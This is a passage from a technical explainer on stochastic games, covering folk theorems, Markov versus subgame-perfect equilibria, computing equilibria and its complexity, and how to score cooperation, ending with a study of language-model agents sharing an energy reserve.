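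The equilibrium in the theorem may not be unique, and it may require players to randomise. The theorem also doesn't cover games with infinitely many states, such as one where a fish stock can take any value. Results for infinite games depend on various technical conditions. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) instead revises the standard definition of a mixed strategy.

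### The folk theorem for stochastic games

Once strategies can depend on history, patient players can reach many more outcomes in equilibrium. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the folk theorem from repeated games to stochastic ones. Marlats (2015), in *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon*, restates the conditions:

- The average payoffs that the players can jointly achieve in the long run are the same from every starting state.
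- Each player's minimax payoff, the lowest long-run average to which the others can hold that player, is the same from every starting state.
- The set of achievable payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.

For any achievable payoffs that give every player more than their minimax, some subgame-perfect equilibrium comes as close to those payoffs as one likes, provided the conditions hold and the players are patient enough. In the theorem, players can randomise using a signal that everyone sees, such as a coin toss.

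In the equilibrium, players punish a deviator for a while and then move to a phase in which the deviator does worse than the punishers. The third condition makes this possible. If three players always received identical payoffs, punishing one would punish all three. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) requires a similar condition for repeated games with three or more players. The first two conditions are specific to stochastic games. Without them, a player might gain by steering the game into a state where later punishments are weak.

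The original two-state game violates the second condition because a constant defector can hold the other player to 60 per round in Low but not in High, where the other player can cooperate alone and get at least 130 per round forever. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium in this game, as the trigger strategies showed, but Dutta's theorem doesn't describe the full set of equilibria. Under the stricter rule, where High requires joint cooperation, a constant defector can also move the game from High to Low. The minimax is then 60 from both states, and all three conditions hold. Sufficiently patient players can therefore come close to any equal payoff between 60 and 200 per round.

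The conditions fail most clearly when a game has states that players cannot leave. Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma once, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and then receive the same payoffs in every later round, whatever they do. Each of the four outcomes leads to its own permanent state. The average payoff is then the same as in a single round, so defecting is dominant for any discount factor. Joint cooperation would give both players 3, well above their minimax of 1, but it is not an equilibrium however patient they are, because players cannot punish anyone after the first round. After joint cooperation, the only achievable payoff is 3 for each player, and after joint defection it is 1 for each, so the first two conditions fail.

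Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-shot game can be the first round of a stochastic game with a permanent state. They rule such cases out by requiring the game to be irreducible, meaning that no single player can prevent the game from reaching any given state. This makes long-run payoffs independent of the starting state. Irreducibility is a stronger requirement than Dutta's conditions. The stricter two-state game meets Dutta's conditions but is not irreducible, because one defector can keep it in Low forever.

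Permanent states don't always prevent cooperation. Permanent damage can even make cooperation easier to sustain, as in the game with a degraded environment. Cooperation depends on whether the other players can still respond when one player is tempted to deviate, or whether that player still has something to lose.

Patience also has to be judged against how fast the state changes. If a player values a payoff next round at 0.99 of the same payoff now, but a forest takes 1,000 rounds to regrow, recovery is too distant to affect the player's decisions much. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, study this case by making rounds ever shorter while keeping the rates of discounting and state changes fixed per unit of time. According to the working-paper version, the set of equilibrium payoffs may then be smaller than the set of payoffs that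 give every player at least the minimax after every history.

### Markov equilibrium or the full set?

Maskin and Tirole give several reasons to prefer Markov equilibria. Considering only these equilibria often leaves far fewer predictions and lets a researcher isolate the effect of a state variable. Markov strategies are also the simplest that are consistent with rationality, in that a player who ignored any more of the past would sometimes earn a lower payoff. And players who disregard past play that no longer affects their payoffs should act the same way whenever they face the same situation.

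The last argument assumes much of what is in dispute. Two rounds with the same fish stock are the same situation only if it doesn't matter whether a player broke an agreement earlier. Punishing that player can benefit everyone, and in the two-state game it raises the average payoff from 138.6 to 175. An evaluator who accepts only Markov equilibria has to count that improvement as a mistake.

The full set of subgame-perfect equilibria includes such agreements, but it also includes a lot else. The following table shows four ways to play the original two-state game with a discount factor of 0.75, starting in Low:

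| Observed play | Average payoffs | Fits the symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium? | Fits some Markov perfect equilibrium? | Fits some subgame-perfect equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in Low and defect in High | 138.6 each | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both always defect | 60 each | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both always cooperate | 175 each | No | No | Yes |
| One always cooperates, the other always defects | 30 and 125 | No | No | No |

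The second row is possible because there are asymmetric Markov equilibria as well as the symmetric one, in which both players cooperate in Low. Suppose both players always defect in Low, but in High one would cooperate and the other would defect. In Low, cooperating alone lowers a player's payoff from 60 to 30 and doesn't change the state. In High, the cooperator gets 130 per round and would average only 92.5 by defecting, while the defector gets 280 and has nothing to gain by switching. Neither player can do better by deviating in either state, so this is a Markov perfect equilibrium, and an observer would see only defection in Low.

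A pair stuck at 60 per round is therefore doing badly because the players have failed to coordinate, though neither is making a mistake given what the other does. Even the Markov restriction gives a single prediction here only if one also assumes that both players use the same strategy.

Both benchmarks are useful. Comparing observed play with a Markov equilibrium shows how much there is for punishment, reciprocity or kindness to explain. Comparing it with the full set of equilibria shows whether selfish players could have sustained the outcome at all. People's behaviour has fitted Markov strategies in some experiments and history-dependent ones in others, so we can't choose the benchmark by what people usually do.

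### How the horizon changes the answer

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, cooperation unravels by backward induction, but in a stochastic game backward induction can support it. Suppose two selfish players in the original two-state game are in Low with two rounds left, and count both rounds equally. Both will defect in the last round, which pays each of them 60 in Low and 190 in High. If both cooperate now, the game moves to High and each gets 100 + 190 = 290. If one defects while the other cooperates, the game stays in Low and the defector gets 125 + 60 = 185. A selfish player therefore does better by cooperating in the next-to-last round if the partner also cooperates.

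In High, with two rounds left, a player whose partner is about to defect gets 130 + 190 = 320 by cooperating and 190 + 60 = 250 by defecting, so even a selfish player should cooperate with a known defector then. In the last round, defecting is dominant in both states. The number of rounds left is therefore payoff-relevant, and a Markov strategy can depend on it.

Marlats gives an example in which cooperation lasts for most of a long game with a known end. The game has three states, each a prisoner's dilemma in which joint cooperation pays 4. Joint defection pays 2 in the first state, 1 in the second and −2 in the third. Suppose the players are in the second state with three rounds left. If both cooperate, they move to the first state, where they defect for the last two rounds, and each gets 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. A player who defects now gets 5, but the game stays in the second state, where joint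 defection pays 1 in each of the last two rounds, for a total of 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. The players can't avoid defecting at the end, but defecting earlier would leave them in a state where joint defection pays less. As the game gets longer, their average payoff approaches 4.

Cooperation is possible here only because the payoffs for joint defection differ between states. If each state had only one equilibrium, with the same payoffs in every state, players could not reward or punish each other at the end, and cooperation would unravel again.

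Marlats also constructs the opposite case. Both states have two equilibria with different payoffs, and Dutta's three conditions hold. In a finitely repeated game with a fixed table, two such equilibria would be enough to support cooperation. In the better state, the players could average 4 and 2.5 in an endless game. But if they know which round is the last, however far off it is, backward induction gives them 3 and 2 in every round before it. So an endless game and a very long one can have quite different equilibria, and a player who knows the length of a test may have good reason to behave differently from one who doesn't.

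If the game has a constant probability of continuing, every round looks like the first, apart from the state. Stationary strategies are then a natural benchmark, and the theorem of Fink and Takahashi applies. The theorem does not apply if players do not discount future payoffs and care only about their long-run average payoff.

The Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, illustrates the problem. In each round, one player secretly picks 0 or 1 and the other guesses the number. The guesser gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and the picker wants to keep that payoff low. The players keep choosing until the guesser first guesses 1, and the guesser then receives that round's payoff in every later round.

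The players have a choice to make in only one state, so a stationary strategy for the guesser is a single number p, the probability of guessing 1. If p is 0, the picker can always choose 1, and every guess is wrong. If p is above 0, the picker can always choose 0, and the guesser will eventually guess 1, be wrong and get 0 for ever. Either way, the guesser's long-run average payoff is 0.

Letting p depend on the date doesn't help. If a guess of 1 is certain to come eventually, the picker always chooses 0. Otherwise, the picker chooses 0 until a guess of 1 has become very unlikely, and 1 from then on. The guesser's long-run average is then close to 0.

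A strategy that uses history does much better. Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that the guesser can get arbitrarily close to an average of one half. Let k be the number of 0s the picker has chosen so far minus the number of 1s, and let N be a fixed whole number. The guesser says 1 with probability

1/(k + N + 1)².

This guarantees an average of at least N/(2(N + 1)), which is 0.45 if N is 9. The guesser takes few risks when the picker has chosen many 0s, because guesses of 0 have often been right, and takes more risks when the picker has chosen many 1s. The state, which has not changed since the first round, contains none of this information.

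With discounting, a stationary strategy is enough for the guesser to guarantee exactly one half. The guesser guesses 1 with probability p = (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 0.2 when the discount factor δ is 0.75 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. This probability shrinks to 0 as δ approaches 1, but a guesser who never guesses 1 guarantees nothing. No single stationary strategy is good for all discount factors close to 1.

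Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, concludes from such cases that a player who wants one strategy that does nearly as well as possible across a range of similar discount factors may have to use history, even though a Markov strategy would be optimal for any single discount factor. This matters in practice because time preferences are rarely known exactly, and in a group such as a government they differ between members. A lone decision-maker with finitely many states and actions doesn't need history for this, so the need comes from facing an opponent.

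It is also harder to prove that an equilibrium exists without discounting. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) presents a game with long-run average payoffs that has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, although every game of its type has a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists therefore often look for a uniform approximate equilibrium, a single combination of strategies under which no player can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy in any sufficiently long game. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that these exist in all finite two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and Vieille extended the result to all finite two-player games in 2000. Neyman's paper, dated July 2026, lists the general question for three or more players as open.

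Some special cases, such as stopping games, have been easier. In a stopping game, each player decides when to stop, and the game ends when somebody does. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) proves that three-player stopping games have approximate equilibria. For larger groups, the proof needs an extra condition on the information that arrives during play. The difficulty comes from the infinite horizon, since backward induction suffices when there is a known last round.

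### Hidden states and shared signals

So far, the players have been able to see the state and each other's actions. Fishers usually see a catch rather than the stock itself. Suppose a fisher thinks that a high stock and a low stock are equally likely, and that a good catch has an 80% probability if the stock is high and a 30% probability if it is low. After one good catch, the probability of a high stock rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.15), or about 73%. After one poor catch, it falls to about 22%. Two fishers with these different catches should perhaps act differently, even though the true stock is the same.

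When the state is hidden, the player's belief about it replaces the state in the analysis. A player who reacts to past catches may still be using a strategy that is Markov in beliefs. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) analyses two-player zero-sum games in this way, starting from an initial belief. If players receive different private signals, each must also form beliefs about what the others believe, which makes the benchmark much harder to compute.

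Hidden actions cause another problem, because players may not know whom to punish. Fudenberg and Yamamoto extend the folk theorem to games in which players see the state and a public signal of what everyone did. Their conditions require the signals to distinguish one player's deviations statistically from another's. If two fishers see only how much the stock has shrunk, and overfishing by either one shrinks it equally, the signal doesn't identify who overfished. They could still punish by both fishing more, but that also hurts the one who kept to the agreement.

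In High, taking turns at defecting earns the pair more than joint cooperation, but the players have to agree on who goes first. A shared signal, such as a public coin toss before each round, can decide who cooperates and who defects. Each player then expects (130 + 280)/2 = 205 per round. With a discount factor of 0.75, obeying is worth 0.25 × 130 + 0.75 × 205, or about 186, to the player chosen to cooperate. Disobeying is worth only about 151 if the pair then reverts to the Markov equilibrium, the same as when players take turns. Counting the first round in Low, each player expects exactly half of the joint maximum.

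Game theorists call this a sunspot equilibrium if a single public signal before play coordinates everyone, and a correlated equilibrium if players can receive different private signals before play. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, a mediator can send private recommendations in every round, and players have no reason to disobey them. Existence is less of a problem for this broader concept. *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (Flesch and Solan, 2023) proves that approximate equilibria of this kind exist in all the games it studies, and Neyman shows that every finite stochastic game has some that also withstand small changes in time preferences.

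An evaluator can easily overlook a signal the players share, such as the round number. Two players could use it to take turns defecting, one in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. An evaluator who looked only at the state would see each player make different choices in the same state and might call them inconsistent.

### Before calling play irrational

A claim that a player was irrational is incomplete until the evaluator has stated what the player was trying to achieve, what the player knew and which alternatives the evaluator compared. In a stochastic game, this means specifying at least the following:

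- The payoffs the player cares about. A choice that is a mistake for a selfish player can be the best one for a kind player.
- The state and what each player can observe of it, including other players' actions and any shared signals.
- The horizon and the discount factor, and whether the players know them. With two rounds left in Low, a selfish player can have a reason to cooperate that has disappeared one round later.
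- The strategies and equilibria that count. Joint cooperation in High violates every Markov perfect equilibrium of the original two-state game and is part of a subgame-perfect one.
- The player's beliefs about the partner. Equilibrium is a property of a combination of strategies, so a player whose partner isn't following an equilibrium may do better by leaving it too.
- The size of the loss that counts as a mistake. In the version of the game that pays 150 for joint defection in High, a player who follows the alternating pattern instead of defecting once in Low gives up less than 1% of the average payoff.

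Some claims need fewer of these assumptions. Suppose a player has watched a partner defect in Low for fifty rounds, has no reason to expect a change, and still cooperates. The player gets 30 per round but could get 60 by defecting, without affecting the state. If the player wants only their own points and understands the rules, cooperating is a mistake at any discount factor and under every equilibrium concept discussed here.

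## How are equilibria of stochastic games computed?

A researcher who wants to compare play with an equilibrium first has to find one. A few lines of algebra are enough for the two-state game. In larger games, the difficulty depends mainly on whether the players' interests are directly opposed.

### Opposed interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Every zero-sum table has a value, which is the average payoff that the row player can guarantee by randomising well, and also the lowest average to which the column player can hold the row player. Shapley's 1953 paper used this fact to solve discounted zero-sum stochastic games:

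1. Guess a value for each state, such as 0.
2. In each state, write a table whose entries are the present payoff plus δ times the guessed value of the next state.
3. Solve each table. Its value is the new guess for that state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses barely change.

This procedure is now called value iteration. Suppose that in state A, two players each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the column player pays the row player 2 and the game ends. If they differ, nobody pays and the players choose again in A. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a guess of v for the value of A, the row player's payoffs are:

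| | Column player: heads | Column player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: heads** | 2 | 0.5v |
| **Row player: tails** | 0.5v | 2 |

Both players do best to choose heads half the time, so the value of the table is the average of 2 and 0.5v, or 1 + v/4. If the first guess is v = 0, the next guesses are 1, 1.25, 1.3125, 1.328 and so on. They converge to 4/3, the solution of v = 1 + v/4. Because the first guess is 0, each later guess is also the exact value of a shorter game, which is 1 if the players stop after one round and 1.25 if they stop after two.

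The guesses always converge because each pass multiplies the distance between any two sets of guesses by at most δ. If two sets differ by at most d in every state, the entries in their corresponding tables differ by at most δd. The values of those tables also differ by at most δd, because no strategy's guarantee changes by more than that. This makes the procedure a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any starting guess. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) goes through the proof in Shapley's own terms, where the game has some chance of ending after every round instead of a discount factor. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) explains that the players also have optimal stationary strategies, which they can read off the final tables.

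The number of passes needed depends on how much weight players give future payoffs. Ten passes are guaranteed to cut the error by a factor of 1,000 when the discount factor is 0.5, but the same guarantee takes almost 700 passes when it is 0.99.

Algorithms usually approximate the equilibria of stochastic games, and in some games they have to. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, by Raghavan, gives an example with a discount factor of 0.5. Matching on the first action gives a payoff of 3, matching on the second gives 1, and play continues after either match. A mismatch gives 0 and ends the game. The value of the game is (2√13 − 4)/3, or about 1.07, which is irrational, so no finite sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can produce it from the payoffs.

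Some methods make more progress in each pass. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method solves the tables as before, but then calculates what the resulting strategies would earn if both players used them for the whole game. In the heads-or-tails game, this gives exactly 4/3 after one pass. Raghavan reports that in tests on random games this method was the fastest whenever it converged, which it doesn't always do. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) presents a method of this type that always converges and that outperformed other convergent algorithms by several orders of magnitude.

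### Mixed interests

All equilibria of a zero-sum table have the same value. When the players' interests are not directly opposed, a table's equilibria can have different payoffs, so step 3 no longer has a single answer.

This happens almost immediately in Vespa and Wilson's original two-state game. On the first pass, defecting is dominant in both states, which gives values of 60 in Low and 190 in High. With δ at 0.75, a player's payoffs on the second pass are:

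| Own choice, partner's choice | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 242.5 | 342.5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 75 | 272.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 170 | 422.5 |
| Defect, defect | 105 | 235 |

Low is now a stag hunt, worth either 242.5 or 105 to each player, and High is a game of chicken. One could add a rule for choosing among equilibria, but the result would depend on the rule. Always choosing the symmetric equilibrium with the highest payoffs leads to a total of about 554 in Low, the value of the alternating Markov equilibrium. Choosing joint defection in Low whenever possible leads to 240, or 60 per round.

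The procedure may also never converge. A tiny change in a table can change which equilibrium the rule picks, so the new values can jump, and the contraction argument fails. Sorin notes that this is why the existence proof for such games relies on Kakutani's theorem.

Multiple equilibria are not the only obstacle. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, describe a game with a unique stationary equilibrium that value iteration can't find. Only player 1 has a choice in state 1, and only player 2 has a choice in state 2:

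| Choice | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 prefers to send if player 2 always keeps, and to keep if player 2 always sends. Player 2 prefers to make the same choice as player 1, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. With a discount factor of 0.75, the only stationary equilibrium has player 1 sending with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

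At that equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to player 1, so player 1 gains nothing by choosing 2/3 over any other probability. The equilibrium probability is 2/3 because that makes player 2 indifferent between its own actions. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that another game has the same action values but different equilibrium probabilities, so a method that derives strategies from action values alone can't find the equilibrium of both games.

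Value iteration on this game, starting from zero, soon repeats the same five pairs of choices. In the order in which the players would use them, they are:

| Round of the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's choice in state 1 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Send | Send |
| Player 2's choice in state 2 | Keep | Keep | Send | Send | Keep |

The cycle is itself an equilibrium, because each choice is optimal given the rest of the schedule. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium. The players need a shared count of the rounds but no memory of what anyone did. In random games with simultaneous moves, one version of value iteration found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. In 26% of the largest games, which had ten states and three actions, none of the eight versions they tried settled on a stationary equilibrium.

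### How hard is the problem?

There is strong evidence that no fast algorithm can find stationary equilibria in every stochastic game. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The evidence involves a class of problems called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution that is easy to check, and each can be translated into a search through a huge maze of one-way corridors, where every room has at most one entrance and one exit. The search starts in a room with an exit but no entrance. At least one other room must have only an entrance or only an exit, and the task is to find one. Following the corridors from the start will eventually lead to such a room, but the path may be extremely long.

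A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would provide a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player payoff table is PPAD-complete. As *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) explains, unless every PPAD problem has a fast algorithm, any fast algorithm for finding equilibria will fail on infinitely many two-player games, even if it only has to find a close approximation. Particular games can still be easy to solve, as the two-state game is.

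A stochastic game with one state and a discount factor of 0 is just a table, so finding a Markov perfect equilibrium is at least as hard. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, proved that finding an approximate one is also no harder, in the sense that the problem is PPAD-complete. Their proof uses a rule for adjusting strategies. For each action in each state, calculate how much more it would earn than the current strategy, counting a loss as zero. Then

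new probability = (old probability + gain)/(1 + sum of all gains in that state).

If a player chooses two actions equally often, and one would earn 0.5 more than the current strategy and the other 0.5 less, the rule changes the first action's probability to (0.5 + 0.5)/1.5 = 2/3 and the second's to 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The rule leaves all strategies unchanged exactly when no player can gain by changing strategy, so its fixed points are the equilibria. It is also continuous, which guarantees a fixed point and puts the search for an approximate one in PPAD. Applying the rule repeatedly might not find such a point.

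For a single table, one way around the difficulty is to settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of actions and tells each player their part, and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator. Linear programming finds such an equilibrium quickly. But Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that finding a stationary one in a stochastic game is PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns, a discount factor of one half and a fixed margin of error. When players take turns, only one acts in each state, so the mediator has nothing to coordinate and a coarse correlated equilibrium is no easier to find than a Nash equilibrium.

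Daskalakis and colleagues proved this outright for equilibria that must hold from every state. For equilibria that need to hold only from the start of the game, the result with a fixed margin of error depended on the PCP for PPAD conjecture, which is that a certain circuit problem remains hard even when a solution may violate a small share of the constraints. OpenAI has since announced a proof, in a paper that *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) dates 25 September 2026. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports the announcement but still treats the conjecture as a hypothesis. If the proof is correct, the result for stochastic games no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

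Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) proved that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-complete when one player alone controls the state. The turn-taking argument doesn't apply to these games, because their coarse correlated equilibria need not reduce to Nash equilibria.

The problem becomes easier if the strategies don't have to be stationary:

| Target | Difficulty |
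|---|---|
| Optimal stationary strategies in a two-player zero-sum game with a fixed discount factor | Fast to approximate |
| Stationary Nash equilibrium with mixed interests | PPAD-hard |
| Stationary coarse correlated equilibrium | PPAD-hard |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium that depends on the state and the round number | Fast to approximate |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium that depends on history | Fast to approximate |

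Backward induction works when strategies may depend on the round number. With a discount factor of 0.75, the rounds after round 19 carry less than 1% of the total weight, so one can cut the game off there. One then solves the payoff tables for round 19, adds the discounted results to the tables for round 18, and continues back to round 1. Any coarse correlated equilibrium will do in each table, because the values can differ from round to round. For a stationary strategy, by contrast, the values it produces must match the values used to calculate it.

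Farina and colleagues point out another way to relax the problem when one player controls the state. The players draw a shared random number before the game and use it to choose their stationary strategies. Simple learning rules then find a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently. The shared number can correlate players' actions across states and rounds, which a stationary mediator cannot do.

### Finding all the equilibrium payoffs

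These methods look for a single equilibrium, but a researcher needs the whole set of subgame-perfect payoffs to know whether selfish players could have sustained a given outcome through threats and promises. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti showed in 1990 how to characterise this set for repeated games, and their method extends to stochastic games with a separate set for each state.

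An equilibrium consists of actions for the present round and a promise about what will follow each possible outcome. The promises are credible only if they are equilibrium payoffs themselves. For two players who see each other's actions and don't randomise privately, the method works as follows:

1. For each state s, start with a set W(s) large enough to contain every possible pair of average payoffs.
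2. Keep a pair v in W(s) only if some combination of actions a supports it. There must be a promised pair w(a′) for every outcome a′, taken from the set for the state that a′ leads to, such that v = (1 − δ)u(a, s) + δw(a) and neither player can gain by changing their own action.
3. Repeat step 2 with the smaller sets until they stop shrinking.

The recursion's limit is exactly the set of subgame-perfect payoffs. The recursion resembles Shapley's, but each pass updates a set of payoffs instead of a single number, so it doesn't require choosing among equilibria during the computation.

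In the original two-state game, one can follow the lower ends of the sets by hand. Start with 30, the lowest payoff in either table. A player in Low can always defect and get at least 60 now, followed by 30 at worst, for an average of 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 30 = 37.5. A player who defects in High gets at least 190 now, which guarantees an average of 70. From the second pass onwards, cooperating in High gives the better guarantee:

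| Pass | Lowest payoff in Low | Lowest payoff in High |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 70 |
| 2 | 43.1 | 85 |
| 3 | 47.3 | 96.3 |
| Limit | 60 | 130 |

The first pass rules out permanent exploitation in Low, which would give one player 125 and the other 30. Joint cooperation in High survives every pass, because a player who defects and then gets 130 per round averages 167.5, less than the 200 from cooperating.

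Each extra player adds a dimension to the payoff sets, and each extra state adds another set, so the method requires a lot of computation for large games. It also doesn't predict which of the remaining payoffs the players will get.

### Searching over candidate policies

A policy is a complete plan for playing the game, and one can treat a choice between policies as a choice in a matrix game. Raghavan describes a theorem that makes this treatment exact for two players when only one of them controls the state. The method is to list every stationary strategy that doesn't randomise and build a suitable payoff table from them. Any Nash equilibrium of that table then yields a stationary equilibrium of the stochastic game. With two actions per state, each player has eight such strategies if there are three states and more than a million if there are 20.

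The practical substitute is to start with a few policies and add others as needed:

1. Choose one or more candidate policies for each player.
2. Play every combination, usually in simulation, and enter the average totals in a payoff table.
3. Find an equilibrium of the table. It may be a mixture, in which each player draws a policy at the start of a run.
4. Hold the other players' mixtures fixed and search for the policy that earns a player the most against them.
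5. If the new policy earns noticeably more, add it to the table and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Computer scientists call this the double oracle method or, when a learning program does the search in step 4, policy-space response oracles. The first three steps alone are called empirical game-theoretic analysis. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of it to model farmers who irrigate and fish along the Amu Darya river in Central Asia. The paper splits the problem into a water game between neighbouring farmers and a fishing game among all of them.

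Step 4 is much easier than finding an equilibrium directly, because the remaining player faces a Markov decision process when the other players' policies are fixed. Garrido-Merchán emphasises that this is no longer true if the other players are learning at the same time.

The first candidate can determine where the search stops. In the original two-state game, starting in Low with a discount factor of 0.75, the results are:

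| First candidate for both players | Policy that the search adds | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | None | 60 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in Low, defect in High | 138.6 |
| Cooperate until a defection, then play the Markov equilibrium | None | 175 |

No policy does better against a constant defector than defecting in Low, so the first search ends immediately. In the second row, the best reply to an unconditional cooperator is to cooperate once and then defect in High forever, which averages 235. Once this policy is added to the table, it is dominant, and both players switch to it. In the third row, no policy earns more than 175 against the trigger strategy. All three searches end at Nash equilibria, but a researcher who ran only one would have no indication that the other two exist.

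### What an approximate equilibrium guarantees

Policies form an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by changing policy. The strength of this guarantee depends on how thorough the search for a better reply has been.

In a small game with fixed Markov opponents, one can solve the player's Markov decision process exactly, so the check for profitable deviations also covers those that depend on history. If the opponents draw a policy at the start of the run, their early moves may reveal which one they drew, and the best reply may have to use that history. If a learning program searches for a better policy and finds none, one may still exist. Simulated payoffs also add sampling error. With 400 runs and a standard deviation of 50, the standard error of an average is 2.5, so gains of a point or two could easily go unnoticed.

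The guarantee also covers only the starting states used in the search. In the original two-state game, a search that starts only in Low accepts two players who always defect, even though either would do better by cooperating in High. Such a search therefore can't establish subgame perfection.

Checking single deviations isn't enough when ε is above zero, because small gains can add up. In the easy version of Vespa and Wilson's 2019 game, with the endogenous rule, suppose both players cooperate in Low and defect in High. Each averages 121.4. Defecting once in Low raises this by 0.9, but a player who defects there every time keeps the game in Low and averages 125, a gain of 3.6. With a discount factor of δ, repeated deviations can gain up to 1/(1 − δ) times as much as the best single deviation, or four times as much when δ is 0.75.

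An approximate equilibrium may not be close to any exact equilibrium of the same type. With a tolerance of 4 cents per round, the alternating pattern in that game counts as an approximate equilibrium in symmetric Markov strategies without randomisation, and it pays each player 121.4. The only exact equilibrium in strategies of that kind is permanent defection, which pays 60.

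## How is play scored when the players change the conditions they face?

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the share of rounds in which players cooperate is a crude but usable score, because cooperating affects payoffs in the same way every round. In a game with a changing state, the effect of an action depends on the state when a player takes it. A household that takes 3 kWh from a full shared battery harms nobody, but taking the same amount from a nearly empty one leaves its neighbours short. Too much restraint can also do harm. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports that groups of language-model agents told to be altruistic sometimes harvested too little and starved.

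The most efficient play may involve some defection. In the High state of Vespa and Wilson's game, for example, a pair earns most when only one of them cooperates. Players also reach different states, so their cooperation rates describe different situations, and reweighting by state only partly solves this problem.

### Three other scores

One alternative is to score the payoffs themselves. If W is the players' total discounted payoff, then

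scaled welfare = (W − W_worst)/(W_best − W_worst),

where W_worst and W_best are the lowest and highest totals that any play could produce from the same starting state. In the original two-state game, starting in Low with a discount factor of 0.75, these correspond to averages of 60 and 178.75 per player.

Another is to compare the states that players reach with a benchmark trajectory, a computed path such as the group optimum. If sₜ is the observed state in round t and s*ₜ is the state on the benchmark path, the average distance over T rounds is

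D = (1/T) Σₜ |sₜ − s*ₜ|.

*Continuous versus Discrete Time in Dynamic Common Pool Resource Game Experiments* (Djiguemde, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) compares people's play with both the group optimum and a Nash equilibrium. A drawback of distance scores is that they keep penalising players for earlier mistakes. A depleted stock may take many rounds to regrow, and each of those rounds adds to D however well the players now behave. Recomputing the best path from each state the players reach avoids this.

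The third score asks how much a player could have gained by switching strategy while the others kept theirs:

lossᵢ = max over π′ of Vᵢ(π′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π).

Here, π is the set of all players' current strategies, π₋ᵢ is the set of strategies of everyone except player i, and Vᵢ is player i's expected discounted payoff. Garrido-Merchán calls the sum of these losses over all players NashConv and recommends it for judging whether programs have reached a Nash equilibrium. A program's average payoff against the partners it trained with can't show whether they have reached one, because it measures the pair rather than the program alone.

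These scores can disagree completely. The table applies them to the two-state game, with both players using the same plan and the loss in cents per round:

| Plan | Cooperation in first five rounds | Scaled welfare | Loss per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate in Low, defect in High | 60% | 0.66 | 0 |
| Cooperate in Low, take turns in High, punish any deviation | 60% | 1 | 0 |
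| Always cooperate | 100% | 0.97 | 60 |
| Cooperate until a defection, then play the Markov equilibrium | 100% | 0.97 | 0 |

Two players who always defect have no loss, although no pair could have a lower total payoff. The second and third plans have the same cooperation rate but very different welfare. The last two produce identical records of play, so no score based on the record alone can distinguish them. To calculate the loss, a researcher has to know what the partner would do after a defection.

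### A shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses several scores. Four copies of the same language model play households that generate their own electricity and share an energy reserve. Each household has a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day and needs 10 kWh at night, 3 kWh of which it can switch off. If every household stores its whole surplus in its own battery, each is still 2.75 kWh short, so the group needs 11 kWh from the reserve each night.

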